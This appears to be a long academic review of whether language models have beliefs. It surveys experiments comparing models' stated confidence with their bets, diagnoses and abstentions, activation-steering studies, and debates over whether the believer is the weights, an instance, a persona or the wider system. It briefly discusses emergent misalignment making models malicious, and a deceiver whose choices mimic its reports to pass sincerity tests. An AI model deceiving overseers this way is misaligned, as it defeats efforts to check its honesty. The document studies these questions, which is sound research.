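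If the market price implies a 60% chance of an event and a model's credence is 75%, the model should bet that the event will happen. It should stake everything if it aims to make as much money as possible on average. If it aims instead to maximise the expected logarithm of its money, which penalises large losses, it should stake a fraction $(0.75 - 0.60)/(1 - 0.60)$, or 37.5%. Pal and colleagues set the models both aims, and checked beforehand that most of them could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin.

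No model, in any condition, bet more than 79% of the time on the side its confidence favoured. The GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not. With the logarithmic aim, most models' bets were on average further from the recommended bets than if they had never bet.

The models saw the market's probability only when they placed their bets, and they could reasonably have revised their own estimates in response. A model that started at 75% might move to 65% after seeing a market price of 60%. It would then bet less, but still on the same side. Learning from the market therefore explains undersized bets better than it explains bets in the wrong direction.

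The bets were fairly stable. When the researchers changed the aim from average money to its logarithm, the directions of a model's bets under the two aims correlated at around 0.85 to 0.90. Pal and colleagues conclude that the models' actions are consistent with one another but not with their beliefs. The bets may instead have reflected what the models believed, while the confidence measures didn't. Or a habit, such as backing the less likely outcome because it pays more, may have made the bets agree without any belief about the events.

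Confidence better predicted whether models would keep an answer after a user said it was wrong. They tended to keep the answers they were more confident in. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the rate of keeping an answer always rises with confidence, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. But the small Llama model scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, so it nearly always became more likely to give up an answer as its confidence rose.

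### Mismatches that came from the scoring

Researchers have to work out what a model said before they can fault it for acting differently. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) shows how much can go wrong in that step. Wang had models play poker and explain their reasoning before each move. A program then searched the explanations for phrases such as "should raise" and compared them with the moves. By this count, Claude Haiku 4.5's moves contradicted its explanations in 26.4% of the decisions the program could parse, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's did in 22.0%.

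Much of this mismatch arose because the program often picked the wrong move when a player mentioned two, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger." When Wang had the models state their decision on a separate labelled line, the mismatch fell to 0.7% for Haiku and 1.8% for Flash-Lite.

Wang's low figures don't show that models generally act on their beliefs. The model gave its labelled decision shortly before its move in the same response, so it only had to repeat itself. Getting from the reasoning to the decision was harder. In a separate test, Haiku wrote down its chance of winning the hand (its *equity*), the share of the pot it would have to put in to continue (the *pot odds*), and a rule for choosing. In one hand, it put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It restated its rule to raise if its equity exceeded the pot odds by more than 0.05, but then decided only to call,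 because the hand was "marginal".

Haiku misapplied the rule 218 times, and in 99.5% of these cases it chose the more cautious move. Someone who was just bad at comparing numbers would make mistakes in both directions. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. It is unclear how much these errors count against the view that Haiku believed its estimates. The rule came from Wang's instructions, and a good poker player might also hesitate to follow such a crude rule with a weak-looking hand, so Haiku may have believed its estimate of 0.42 but doubted the rule.

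### Testing a stated belief without knowing what the model wants

Pal and colleagues told the models what to aim for and assumed that they complied. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this assumption. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. The model could diagnose the disease, rule it out, or decline to decide. If the stated probability is the belief behind the diagnosis, two conditions should hold.

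The first is that the choice carries no information about the outcome beyond what the stated belief already contains. If $p$ is the stated probability, $a$ is the choice, and $\theta = 1$ means that the patient has the disease, then:

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid p, a) = P(\theta = 1 \mid p)$$

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it, so its reports match the overall rate. In separate conversations, it diagnoses the disease in 50 of these patients, 22 of whom have it, and rules it out in the other 50, 8 of whom have it. The disease is more common among the patients it diagnosed, even though it gave all 100 the same probability. The model must have used information in its diagnoses that it left out of its reports.

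The second condition is that the choices move with the stated belief, which makes the belief action-guiding. With two options, this simply means that the model diagnoses the disease more often as its stated probability rises. With three, the researchers need a way to say which options suit a sick patient best. Let $q_a(p)$ be how often the model chooses $a$ at stated probability $p$, and let $d_a$ be how much better $a$ is if the patient has the disease than if the patient doesn't. Then, whenever $p < p'$:

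$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a \;\le\; \sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a$$

Suppose $d_a$ is 0 for ruling the disease out, 0.4 for declining to decide and 1 for diagnosing it. At a stated probability of 20%, a model rules the disease out in 70% of cases, declines in 20% and diagnoses in 10%, so the sum is 0.18. At 60%, the figures are 20%, 30% and 50%, and the sum rises to 0.62, so the choices have moved towards diagnosis, as they should.

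Neither condition requires the researchers to know the model's utility function, which is the value it places on each outcome. Depending on its utilities, a model might diagnose the disease at a stated probability of 5% or only at 80%. In either case, if two patients have the same stated probability, any difference in the model's choices should be due to chance, and so unrelated to which patient is ill. To test the second condition, the researchers search for values of $d_a$ that would make the sums rise with the stated probability, and the model fails only if there are none.

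Yamin and colleagues assume that the model's values depend on the choice and the disease, not on other details of the case. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease more readily in older patients because it thinks missing the disease is worse in them. Since older patients are also more often ill, its choices would carry extra information about who is ill, and it would fail the first test even if it reported its beliefs sincerely. They point out that without some such restriction, preferences alone could explain any pattern of choices.

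They tested four models on four tasks, which covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed a strict statistical test of the first condition. To measure the failures, they predicted who was ill, first from the model's stated probability alone and then from that probability and the model's choice together. The table gives the average reduction in error from adding the choice, and the number of tasks in which choices clearly rose with the stated probability.

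| Model | Reduction in error | Choices clearly rose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 tasks |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 tasks |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 tasks |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 tasks |

A perfect model would have a reduction of zero, which is within the margins of error for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The reduction differed greatly between tasks. For heart disease, adding the choice reduced the error by 16.3% on average across the four models. The models met the second condition more consistently. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated it, and only slightly. The results for the other six combinations of model and task were compatible with choices that stayed level or rose.

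Yamin and colleagues prove that a model that meets both conditions behaves exactly like *some* nearly rational agent that holds the stated belief, where "nearly rational" allows for noise in its choices. Both conditions are necessary. For example, a model that gave random probabilities and made random diagnoses would meet the first but not the second. Even meeting both wouldn't prove sincerity, because a clever enough deceiver could make its choices match its reports.

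### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder don't treat any single answer as the belief. They suppose that a model has a hidden degree of belief, $z$, about each case, and that each of its answers reflects $z$ with some noise. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they assume:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{1 - \Pr(\text{yes})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1 - z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief. Together, $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ determine the value of $z$ at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. For example, if $\alpha_j$ is 2.77 and $\beta_j$ is 4, that value is 1/3, and the model would screen about 6% of the time when $z$ is 0.2 and 76% of the time when $z$ is 0.4.

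*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* applies this to nine models in three domains, with 500 cases per domain. In the medical domain, models judged whether people in a US health survey had chronic kidney disease. In the social domain, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the scientific domain, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

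For every case, a model gave 16 separate outputs. Three were judgements of probability: a number, a choice among five ranges, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions. One had no stated threshold, and the other 12 used four thresholds, each stated once as a probability, once as costs and once as a bet.

The researchers then inferred $z$ from the three probability judgements to predict the decisions, and from the decisions to predict the judgements. They scored the predictions mainly by *concordance*, which is how often the prediction correctly ranks two cases in which the model gave different answers. Guessing would score 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and less capable models did much worse. Two more complicated versions, one with a second hidden number and one with more flexible curves, predicted no better, so a single number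 seems to be enough for these tasks.

When the researchers left out one of the three framings, one of the domains, or both, they could still predict the most capable models' missing decisions from the remaining data. For the best models, the answer to a direct question about the probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Asking such a model how likely something is therefore works fairly well for predicting its decisions.

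Weaker models were sensitive to the wording. They often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently, and the probability at which they switched didn't match the threshold in their instructions. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest, deviated more from the instructions than Qwen3 32B, which deviated more than GPT-5.6 Terra. These effects were largely absent in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, but don't hold them as probabilities to which they can apply a rule.

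Parsing failures may also have affected some of these comparisons. The researchers kept only the cases in which they could parse all 16 outputs. For Llama 3.1 70B in Werewolf, that was 63% of cases, and nobody knows whether its answers in the other 37% were as consistent with each other.

The answers might also agree simply because they are all about the same patient. If the patient is old and has high blood pressure, the model is more likely to give a high number and to decide to screen, even if it forms no overall view of the case. A further experiment partly addresses this possibility by keeping the case the same and varying the model's reasoning.

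### Branching after shared reasoning

Smolin and Wilder ran this experiment on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They gave a model a case and asked it to reason about how likely the event was, without telling it to commit to a number. They collected five passages of reasoning for each case, then continued each passage five times independently, asking for a probability each time. With 30 cases per domain, each model gave 750 answers per domain.

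Suppose a model writes two passages about a Werewolf player. One focuses on how she changed the subject, and the five answers that follow it are between 55% and 65%. The other focuses on her good reasons for staying quiet, and the answers that follow it are between 25% and 35%. In this invented example, nearly all the variation comes from the difference between the passages. In the real data, the choice of passage typically accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to a case.

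The researchers repeated this with 20 passages per case and all 16 outputs. They could predict a model's decisions from its probability judgements, and its judgements from its decisions, even when the two followed different passages. But they usually predicted better, sometimes much better, when both followed the same passage. Since the case was the same throughout, this extra agreement must come from what the model wrote while reasoning, not from facts about the patient or the player. This bears on whether the belief would belong to the weights or to the particular conversation.

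The sceptic can still reply that the model merely picked up hints from the preceding passage when it wrote each continuation. But people also work out a view by reasoning and then rely on it when they decide, so this explanation doesn't exclude belief. It does mean that the agreement between answers depends partly on text the model can reread.

### Changing a model's confidence

All the studies so far compare what models say with what they choose, so they can't show that one causes the other. To test for causation, researchers have changed models' internal activations and observed the effect on the models' choices.

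Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied when models decline to answer. They asked GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the answers. Then they asked the same questions with an extra option to abstain. The model abstained in 56.6% of cases, and its earlier confidence predicted these abstentions far better than the difficulty of the questions did. At 77% confidence, it was about as likely to answer as to abstain.

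For the causal test, they used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could access. They subtracted its average activations on low-confidence questions from those on high-confidence ones. They then added this difference to the model's activations on new questions to push it towards high confidence, or subtracted it to push the model towards low confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time under the strongest push towards high confidence.

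The experiment shows that this internal pattern affects the choice, but the pattern may not represent only confidence. The researchers selected the questions by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with the probability it gave to the fifth option, abstaining, so some of what they added may have been a tendency to pick that option. Their analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, but the same objection applies to that shift.

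Two other results help explain the mismatches in other studies. When the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a certain threshold, it was much too cautious. At 80% confidence, it was as likely to abstain as to answer even when the threshold was only about 46%. Its confidence still strongly affected its choices. The researchers also asked models to rate their confidence in words, and these ratings correlated only weakly with the confidence from answer probabilities, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Both measures helped predict abstention, so each seems to miss something that affects the choice.

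Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues intervened on the content of an answer instead. They looked for internal activations from which they could decode one of two rival answers, such as "Nissan" and "Fiat" for the maker of a car. Then, while the model was reasoning, they amplified the answer it had *not* chosen. On factual questions, this shifted the probabilities towards the amplified answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance, though the model did not necessarily change its answer. Representing Fiat is also not enough for believing *that* Fiat made the car, since a model could represent Fiat while denying this. The experiment shows that such representations influence what the model writes, but a word that someone had just mentioned would also influence it.

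### How the findings fit together

In one study, models bet against their beliefs most of the time, while in the other, a single belief predicts their decisions with a concordance of 0.9. The newest models in Smolin and Wilder's study are more capable than any that Pal and colleagues tested, which probably explains part of the difference. The two studies also measure different things, so their findings are compatible.

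Concordance measures only whether a model ranks cases correctly. Suppose a model gives three patients probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60%, and may bet on each at 2:1. It should accept the second and third bets but accepts only the third, so one of its three decisions is wrong. Its concordance is still 1, because it accepted the bet on the patient with the highest probability and declined the others. GPT-4o's excessive caution about answering and a weak model's reluctance to bet are mistakes of this kind.

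By contrast, the direction of a bet against a market depends on the exact numbers. If the market probability is 50% and a model's credence is 55%, measuring that credence six percentage points too low makes the bet appear to be on the wrong side. The confidence that Pal and colleagues took from a one-letter answer, with no reasoning beforehand, could easily be off by that much. In Smolin and Wilder's study, the models reasoned before giving each of the 16 outputs.

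Yamin and colleagues' test is strict enough to detect even a small amount of information that a model leaves out of its reports, so a model can fail it and still make choices that are easy to predict from what it says. Like Smolin and Wilder, Yamin and colleagues found that the mismatch is smaller in more capable models. Wang's results are consistent with these findings, because a model can repeat a decision it has just written down far more easily than it can reach compatible conclusions in separate conversations.

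On the evidence so far, capable models' estimates guide their choices in tasks where the prompt states what is uncertain and what is at stake. How precisely the choices follow the estimates depends on the model, the wording and how researchers measure the estimates. Whether this amounts to belief is a separate question.

### What single decisions leave untested

Nearly all of these decisions are *single-shot*, in that the model reads a case, picks an option, and the task ends. The prompt also names the event that matters. A model that has to screen patients "if the probability that they have CKD is at least" 20% can hardly overlook the disease. The museum assistant gets no such reminder about closing days when someone asks it to book a visit, so it could do very well on all 16 of Smolin and Wilder's outputs, with the museum's closing day in place of kidney disease, and still book a Monday.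 Juliet would also do well if someone asked her directly to bet on whether the races are equally intelligent, but her problem appears when she is thinking about something else.

Longer tasks also give a believer more ways to act on a belief. A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis orders another test instead of starting treatment. A medical model that asks a patient no further questions may be overconfident, or it may think that questions burden the patient. Yamin and colleagues mention that reliable measures of belief could help to distinguish these explanations, but their own tasks didn't let the models ask questions.

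A single decision also can't test whether a belief lasts. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) tests this with a version of Twenty Questions, in which the model secretly picks something from a list and has to keep to its choice while a user asks yes-or-no questions. Its answers might contradict one another. They might also be consistent even though it never settled on anything, because it could make up each answer to fit the earlier ones and name a suitable object at the end. A person can remember the choice, but a model whose weights stay fixed, and which hasn't written its choice anywhere it can still read, would have to arrive at the same choice again every time it answers.

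## Which thing would hold the belief

Two visitors open separate conversations with a museum's AI assistant. It tells one that the museum is closed on Mondays and the other that it is open every day. If two clerks had given these answers, at least one would be wrong, but neither would have contradicted himself. If the same clerk had given both, his colleagues would wonder what he believed. The assistant has contradicted itself only if a single believer gave both answers.

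Many consistency tests compare answers from separate conversations. Yamin and colleagues, for instance, asked for a probability in one conversation and a diagnosis in another. Millière and Buckner report the concern that models' answers vary too much between prompts for the models to have stable belief-like states. But if each conversation has its own believer, this variation might be ordinary disagreement between believers.

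There are four main candidates for the believer. The *weights* are the same in every conversation. An *instance* is the model together with the text of one conversation. A *character* is a recognisable set of apparent beliefs, values and traits, such as the helpful assistant or a role-played Charles Darwin, and it may appear in one conversation or in many. The *wider system* includes the model's tools and any notes it keeps between conversations. The choice affects what counts as a contradiction, as forgetting, or as a change of mind:

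| Believer | Contradiction | Forgetting | Change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Different conversations give different closing days. | After further training, the model can't name the closing day in any conversation. | Retraining on a new timetable changes the answer everywhere. |
| Instance | The assistant says "closed on Mondays", then books Monday in the same conversation. | The visitor's message about the closing day drops out of the context window. | The visitor pastes in a new timetable and the assistant corrects itself. |
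| Character | The same character gives both answers. | The character returns without something it had accepted. | The character accepts new evidence, and no other character replaces it. |
| Wider system | The stored note says "closed on Mondays", but the assistant books Monday. | Someone deletes the note, or a search fails to find it. | The assistant rewrites the note, and later conversations use the new version. |

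### Chalmers on what users talk to

Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who believe that a new entity has emerged from their long conversations with a chatbot. He calls this entity Aura and asks what such people are talking to. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list his five criteria. Whatever the user is talking to should actually process the messages and produce the replies, last through the conversation, have fairly coherent beliefs and desires, have the ones it appears to have, and be a single unified system. (By beliefs and desires he means quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.)

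He rejects the model itself for three reasons. It is an abstract mathematical function, which could exist without ever being run. It doesn't change during a conversation. And it behaves so differently in different conversations that no coherent set of beliefs fits all its behaviour. The third reason matters most here, but it applies to some beliefs more than others. A capable model will say that Paris is the capital of France in nearly every conversation, so anyone who attributes that belief to the model itself will predict its answers well.

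The hardware isn't a better candidate, because servers in New York, Texas and California may produce successive replies in the same conversation, and one processor can handle many conversations at once. An instance of the model can stay the same whichever machines run it. But some services switch between a standard model and a reasoning model during a conversation, which changes the instance, and Chalmers doesn't think this changes who the user is talking to. He therefore proposes the *thread*, a series of instances in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before it.

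Chalmers compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which some people have one set of memories at work and another at home. He is sympathetic to the view that personal identity depends on psychological connections such as memory rather than on the body. On that view, the two visitors who got different answers were talking to two different interlocutors, even though both ran on the same weights.

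Congdon objects that one could in principle alternate between two companies' models at every token and probably still get coherent text. He concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens. But coherent text doesn't show how many believers produced it, since two people can finish each other's sentences. His more serious objection is that a user can tell the assistant to play a villain, and its apparent beliefs reverse at once although the thread continues. We can't tell from the thread account whether the assistant has changed its mind, contradicted itself or started playing a part.

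### What lasts through a conversation

Jonathan Birch argues that nothing in a chatbot lasts long enough to be the user's partner in conversation. He says each step is a separate event, perhaps in a different data centre, and only the written record connects them. Beckmann and Butlin object that this overlooks the intermediate results that a model stores for each token and uses when it processes later ones. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 sets of these results per layer, so its prediction at the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions.

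Some of these links seem to carry plans. Researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A pattern representing "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line and influenced the words leading to that ending. If another model took over halfway through, it couldn't use Claude's stored results. It would have to process the transcript from the beginning and might aim for a different last word. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation contains two minds in succession if it switches models, so they prefer the instance to Chalmers's thread.

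When the *same* model continues a conversation on another server, it usually also has to reprocess the transcript, but it arrives at almost identical internal states. This helps their case against the thread but weakens their reply to Birch. If the transcript and the weights are enough to rebuild those states, the links add no further information. The reply does show that later words depend on internal states formed earlier, which matters to anyone who thinks beliefs are internal states.

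The rhyme example also suits Beckmann and Butlin's argument because the plan appears nowhere in the text. But if the visitor has written that the museum is closed on Mondays, any competent model that takes over will read it. Beckmann and Butlin accept that a new model may well recreate some of the old one's representations, such as its representations of the topic. So whether the believer is the instance or the thread makes little practical difference for beliefs that someone has spelled out in the conversation.

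### Whose belief does a character express?

*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) argues that we should understand a chatbot's behaviour as role-play. On the related *simulator* view, a pretrained model can simulate a physician, a Shakespearean villain or a conspiracy theorist, depending on the prompt. If the physician recommends a vaccine and the conspiracy theorist warns against it, the model hasn't contradicted itself, just as a novelist doesn't contradict herself when two of her characters disagree. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) similarly treats talking with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe.

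But a novelist has beliefs of her own, and the role-play view doesn't tell us whether anything behind a chatbot's characters has beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether what a character says differs from what the model represents as true. They had models play 15 historical figures, including Darwin, and chose false claims that each figure would have accepted, such as that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". They used linear probes to measure how far the model's representation of these claims moved from the average false statement (0) towards the average true one (1).

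After training on 300 answers in character, Llama 3.3 70B nearly always identified itself as the character, but the false claims moved by only 0.05. When the researchers presented one of these claims as the model's own answer and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," the model stood by it 14% of the time. It stood by true claims that the character would also have accepted 65% of the time. It often gave up a false claim without dropping the role. More intensive character training moved the false claims by about 0.12, and the model then defended 62% of them.

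Another kind of training changed the probe scores more. In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes it malicious in general. The scores of false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities moved by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of all the false claims in this part of the study. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may track how plausible a statement is instead of whether the model believes it, and a claim's probe score only weakly predicted whether the model would defend it. Still, both measures suggest that a model can speak as Darwin without coming to believe what he believed, and that deeper training makes the separation between speaking and believing less clear.

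Other evidence suggests that a conversation can change more than the role. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a model may represent a claim as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. This mostly affected claims relevant to the conversation, while representations of generic information generally stayed the same. The instance might have changed its mind if the user gave good evidence, but the change might be part of the role-play if the user only set up a story.

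### Personas as believers

Beckmann and Butlin distinguish shallow roles like Darwin from *personas*, which are stable sets of dispositions that recur across conversations. The helpful assistant is one, and they think the malicious character in emergent misalignment is another. They cite a study by Christina Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 roles and compared the models' internal activations. Between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. In a conversation that led a model to claim consciousness, as Aura does, its activations moved away from those typical of the assistant. When the researchers prevented this movement, the model no longer behaved like Aura.

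Beckmann and Butlin then edited the stored activations from such a conversation to make the model's earlier replies more assistant-like internally, but left the text unchanged. They asked "Who are you?" ten times. The unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a language model every time. This is a small experiment on one model, but it suggests that a persona persists partly through stored activations.

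They propose two ways to count believers by persona. On the *instance-persona* view, the believer is the part of an instance in which one persona is active. If the assistant says the museum is closed on Mondays, then turns into Aura and says it never closes, two believers have disagreed. On the *model-persona* view, the believer is the set of mechanisms that produce a persona wherever it appears. This would mean the two visitors were talking to the same helpful assistant, so it did contradict itself.

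A comparison with Phineas Gage counts against the instance-persona view. Gage was a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head. People usually regard him as one man who changed, partly because he kept his memories, and Aura likewise has access to everything the assistant learned earlier in the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin consider this a real drawback of the view, but reply that a persona's behaviour is easier to explain with one coherent set of beliefs.

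The main problem for the model-persona view is that nothing connects a persona's separate conversations. Suppose one user credibly tells Aura that an event happened after the model's training ended, and another user credibly tells it that the event didn't happen. On this view Aura is a single believer, so it believes both. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. The comparison is imperfect because a person who changes her mind gives up the earlier belief, whereas Aura continues to use both beliefs and neither conversation can correct the other. The view also needs personas to have natural boundaries, and the evidence for these is still limited.

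Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, locate the character in the exchange between user and model. The character could therefore survive a change of model, as the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride* survives when a new man takes the name. They don't count every character as a mind. When Roberta plays a ruthless queen in Dungeons & Dragons, one can predict the queen's behaviour from Roberta's desires and her beliefs about the queen, so there is no need to posit a third mind besides hers and her fellow player's. They argue that a chatbot's character is different because its behaviour can't be predicted in this way from a coherent mind behind it.

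This argument works better for the helpful assistant than for Darwin. An assistant playing Darwin at the user's request will make claims about the aether but may retract them when challenged. We can explain both behaviors by attributing beliefs to the assistant, so by Keeling and Street's test we don't need to attribute a separate mind to this Darwin.

### Memory and tools

Suppose the museum assistant writes "closed on Mondays" in a file that it reads at the start of every conversation. Both visitors should now get the same answer. If one of them doesn't, the wider system has failed to use something it stored. BeliefBank was a system of this kind, with a separate memory of a model's answers.

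Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a belief can be partly outside the head. Their example was Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps a museum's address in a notebook. He always has the notebook with him and trusts it without hesitation, so they held that he believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up. By this standard, the contents of a file that the assistant always reads and relies on could be among its beliefs. The museum's website is a weaker candidate, since the assistant may not open it.

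The proposal is that the *system* believes what is written in the file, because it uses the file to answer questions and make bookings. This answers the objection that a file is no more a believer than the sign on the museum door. It is harder to say where the system ends. If thousands of assistants read the same file, they might be parts of one believer or separate believers who consult the same reference book.

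### Is dividing the believer just an excuse?

With so many candidates, one could explain away any inconsistency by adding another believer. One could say that two conversations that disagree have different believers, or that the persona changed partway through a conversation that contradicts itself. Taken far enough, this gives every sentence its own believer, and no test could count against belief. Beckmann and Butlin report a safeguard from Goldstein and Lederman. The believer should be something whose behaviour we can predict with a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely.

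Testers can apply this by checking whether answers predict one another better within a proposed unit than across units. Suppose they ask two questions about Mondays in each of 100 conversations, and for each question, 60 answers imply that the museum is closed and 40 that it is open. If the two answers in a conversation were unrelated, they would agree in about 52% of conversations (0.6² + 0.4²). If they agree in 95%, the testers have good reason to treat each conversation as having its own view. If they agree in only 52%, grouping the answers by conversation doesn't help predict them. The questions should differ enough that the model can't simply repeat its earlier answer, and the testers should choose the units before they see the results.

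Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment gives some support to treating each conversation as a separate believer, because a model's judgements and decisions usually predicted each other better when they followed the same passage of reasoning. Implanted facts support treating the weights as the believer. A model trained on documents about hot ovens uses 450°F in one conversation after another, so attributing one belief to the weights predicts more than attributing a separate belief to each conversation. The best unit may therefore depend on how the model acquired the belief. The weights are a good candidate for what it learned in training, and the instance for what it read or worked out in one conversation.

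Treating each conversation as a separate believer also excuses less inconsistency than it seems to. Before the two visitors write anything, their assistants have the same weights and the same instructions. If the assistant reliably says yes both to "Is the museum closed on Mondays?" and to "Is the museum open on Mondays?", each visitor's assistant would have given the opposite view had its visitor used the other wording. Both assistants have the same conflicting dispositions, although each shows only one. Separate conversations can therefore show what a single instance *would* have said, and the mismatches Yamin and colleagues found can count against each instance. The excuse works better if the visitors gave their assistants different information.

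A similar standard applies to dividing one human mind into fragments. But Lewis's conflicting beliefs about the streets of Princeton belonged to one person, who could bring them together and correct them. Two conversations with the museum assistant normally share no information, so they are more like two clerks than two fragments of one clerk's mind. If the conversations shared a memory, the assistant could compare the two answers and would have less excuse for leaving the conflict unresolved.

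## Whether consistent behaviour is enough or an inner state is needed

Suppose an AI museum assistant says in every conversation that the museum is closed on Mondays, tells visitors that they can't see the exhibition that day, and books them in for Tuesday. It doesn't change its answer when visitors merely insist that it is wrong, but it does when they show it a new timetable. Some philosophers would say that this is enough for it to believe that the museum is closed on Mondays. Others would first want to know what produces the behaviour.

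### The case that behaviour is enough

Dennett heard the designer of a chess program complain that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful to opponents, who could plan to chase the program's queen around the board. But no line of its code contained an instruction to bring the queen out early, and the habit came from many rules about other things. Dennett concluded that a system can have a belief without any inner sentence that expresses it. The designer's remark is true because it describes a real pattern in what the program does.

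Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take an interpretationist approach to ChatGPT in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* An interpretationist has to attribute beliefs and desires together. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, cite Stalnaker's version of this idea, which is that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

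The assistant's Tuesday bookings make sense if it wants visitors to see the exhibition and believes the museum is closed on Mondays. They would also make sense if it wanted visitors to find the doors locked and believed the museum was closed on Tuesdays. But then its answers about opening hours would have to be lies, and its helpfulness about everything else would need a separate explanation. The first interpretation is simpler and predicts at least as well, so interpretationists accept it. Interpretationists look for the sort of evidence that Smolin and Wilder found when they successfully predicted a model's decisions from a single hidden number.

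Schwitzgebel calls his view of belief *superficialism*. It holds that whether someone believes something depends entirely on facts near the surface. For a behaviourist, those facts are actual and possible behaviour. Schwitzgebel adds conscious experiences and dispositions to enter further mental states, such as a new belief that follows from the old one. Neurons and low-level architecture lie below the surface, so they matter only because they produce these dispositions.

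He imagines an alien whose insides are as different from ours as possible. It sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees and recoils. It would never buy a pair, except as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most people would say it believes plaid dungarees are hideous, but they would not say this of a being built exactly like us that had none of these reactions.

Schwitzgebel also gives a practical argument for defining belief by dispositions. Suppose Jordan turned out to have the same dispositions as everyone else but a different inner structure, and scientists decided that he only "schmelieves" things. His friends would still want a word for what believing and schmelieving have in common, because they care about what Jordan will say, do and feel. That word would soon be more useful than "believe". Schwitzgebel answers the complaint that this is unscientific by pointing out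 that psychologists study extraversion without defining it by its basis in the brain. A theory that ties belief to human architecture would be a theory only of human belief, and would rule out aliens and machines without examining them.

These arguments show that beings with very different inner workings could share a belief. Most representationalists agree, since an inner state with the right role could exist in silicon or in an alien, but they deny that every kind of inner workings would be enough.

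### Block's look-up machine

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses sensibly using only a list of every sensible conversation up to a certain length, written by its programmers. When a person types something, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. For the museum, the programmers would write down how a well-informed clerk would answer every possible series of questions, and which date the clerk would book. The machine would then behave exactly like the assistant that never slips. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

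This machine's answer about opening hours and its booking for Tuesday are separate entries in the list, and neither helps to produce the other. Nothing in the machine represents the museum as closed. When a clerk gives the same answer and makes the same booking, the belief that the museum is closed explains both. Representationalists say that a belief is a state that causes behaviour in this way, so on their view the machine has no beliefs.

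Those who think consistent behaviour is enough for belief can reply that nobody could build Block's machine, which takes its replies from a list. If a visitor could send any of 1,000 sensible messages at each turn, a conversation of 20 turns would require about $1000^{20}$, or $10^{60}$, entries, while the earth contains only about $10^{50}$ atoms. Block accepted that the machine was impossible in practice, but held that this doesn't matter to a theory of what intelligence *is*. An interpretationist could also accept that the machine has beliefs. Schwitzgebel notes that behaviourism and interpretationism have an equally strange consequence, that a figure of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if it somehow behaved like a believer. Alternatively, an interpretationist could require that the behaviour not come from a list, which would concede that belief depends partly on what happens inside.

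The table compares the theories on the same cases.

| Case | Interpretationism | Schwitzgebel's superficialism | Representationalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant in which one inner state represents the museum as closed and guides every answer and booking | Believes it | Has the belief\*, and the full belief only with the right conscious experience | Believes it |
| A look-up machine that gives the same answers and makes the same bookings | Believes it, unless the theory adds a condition about the inside | Same verdict as for the assistant above | Doesn't believe it |
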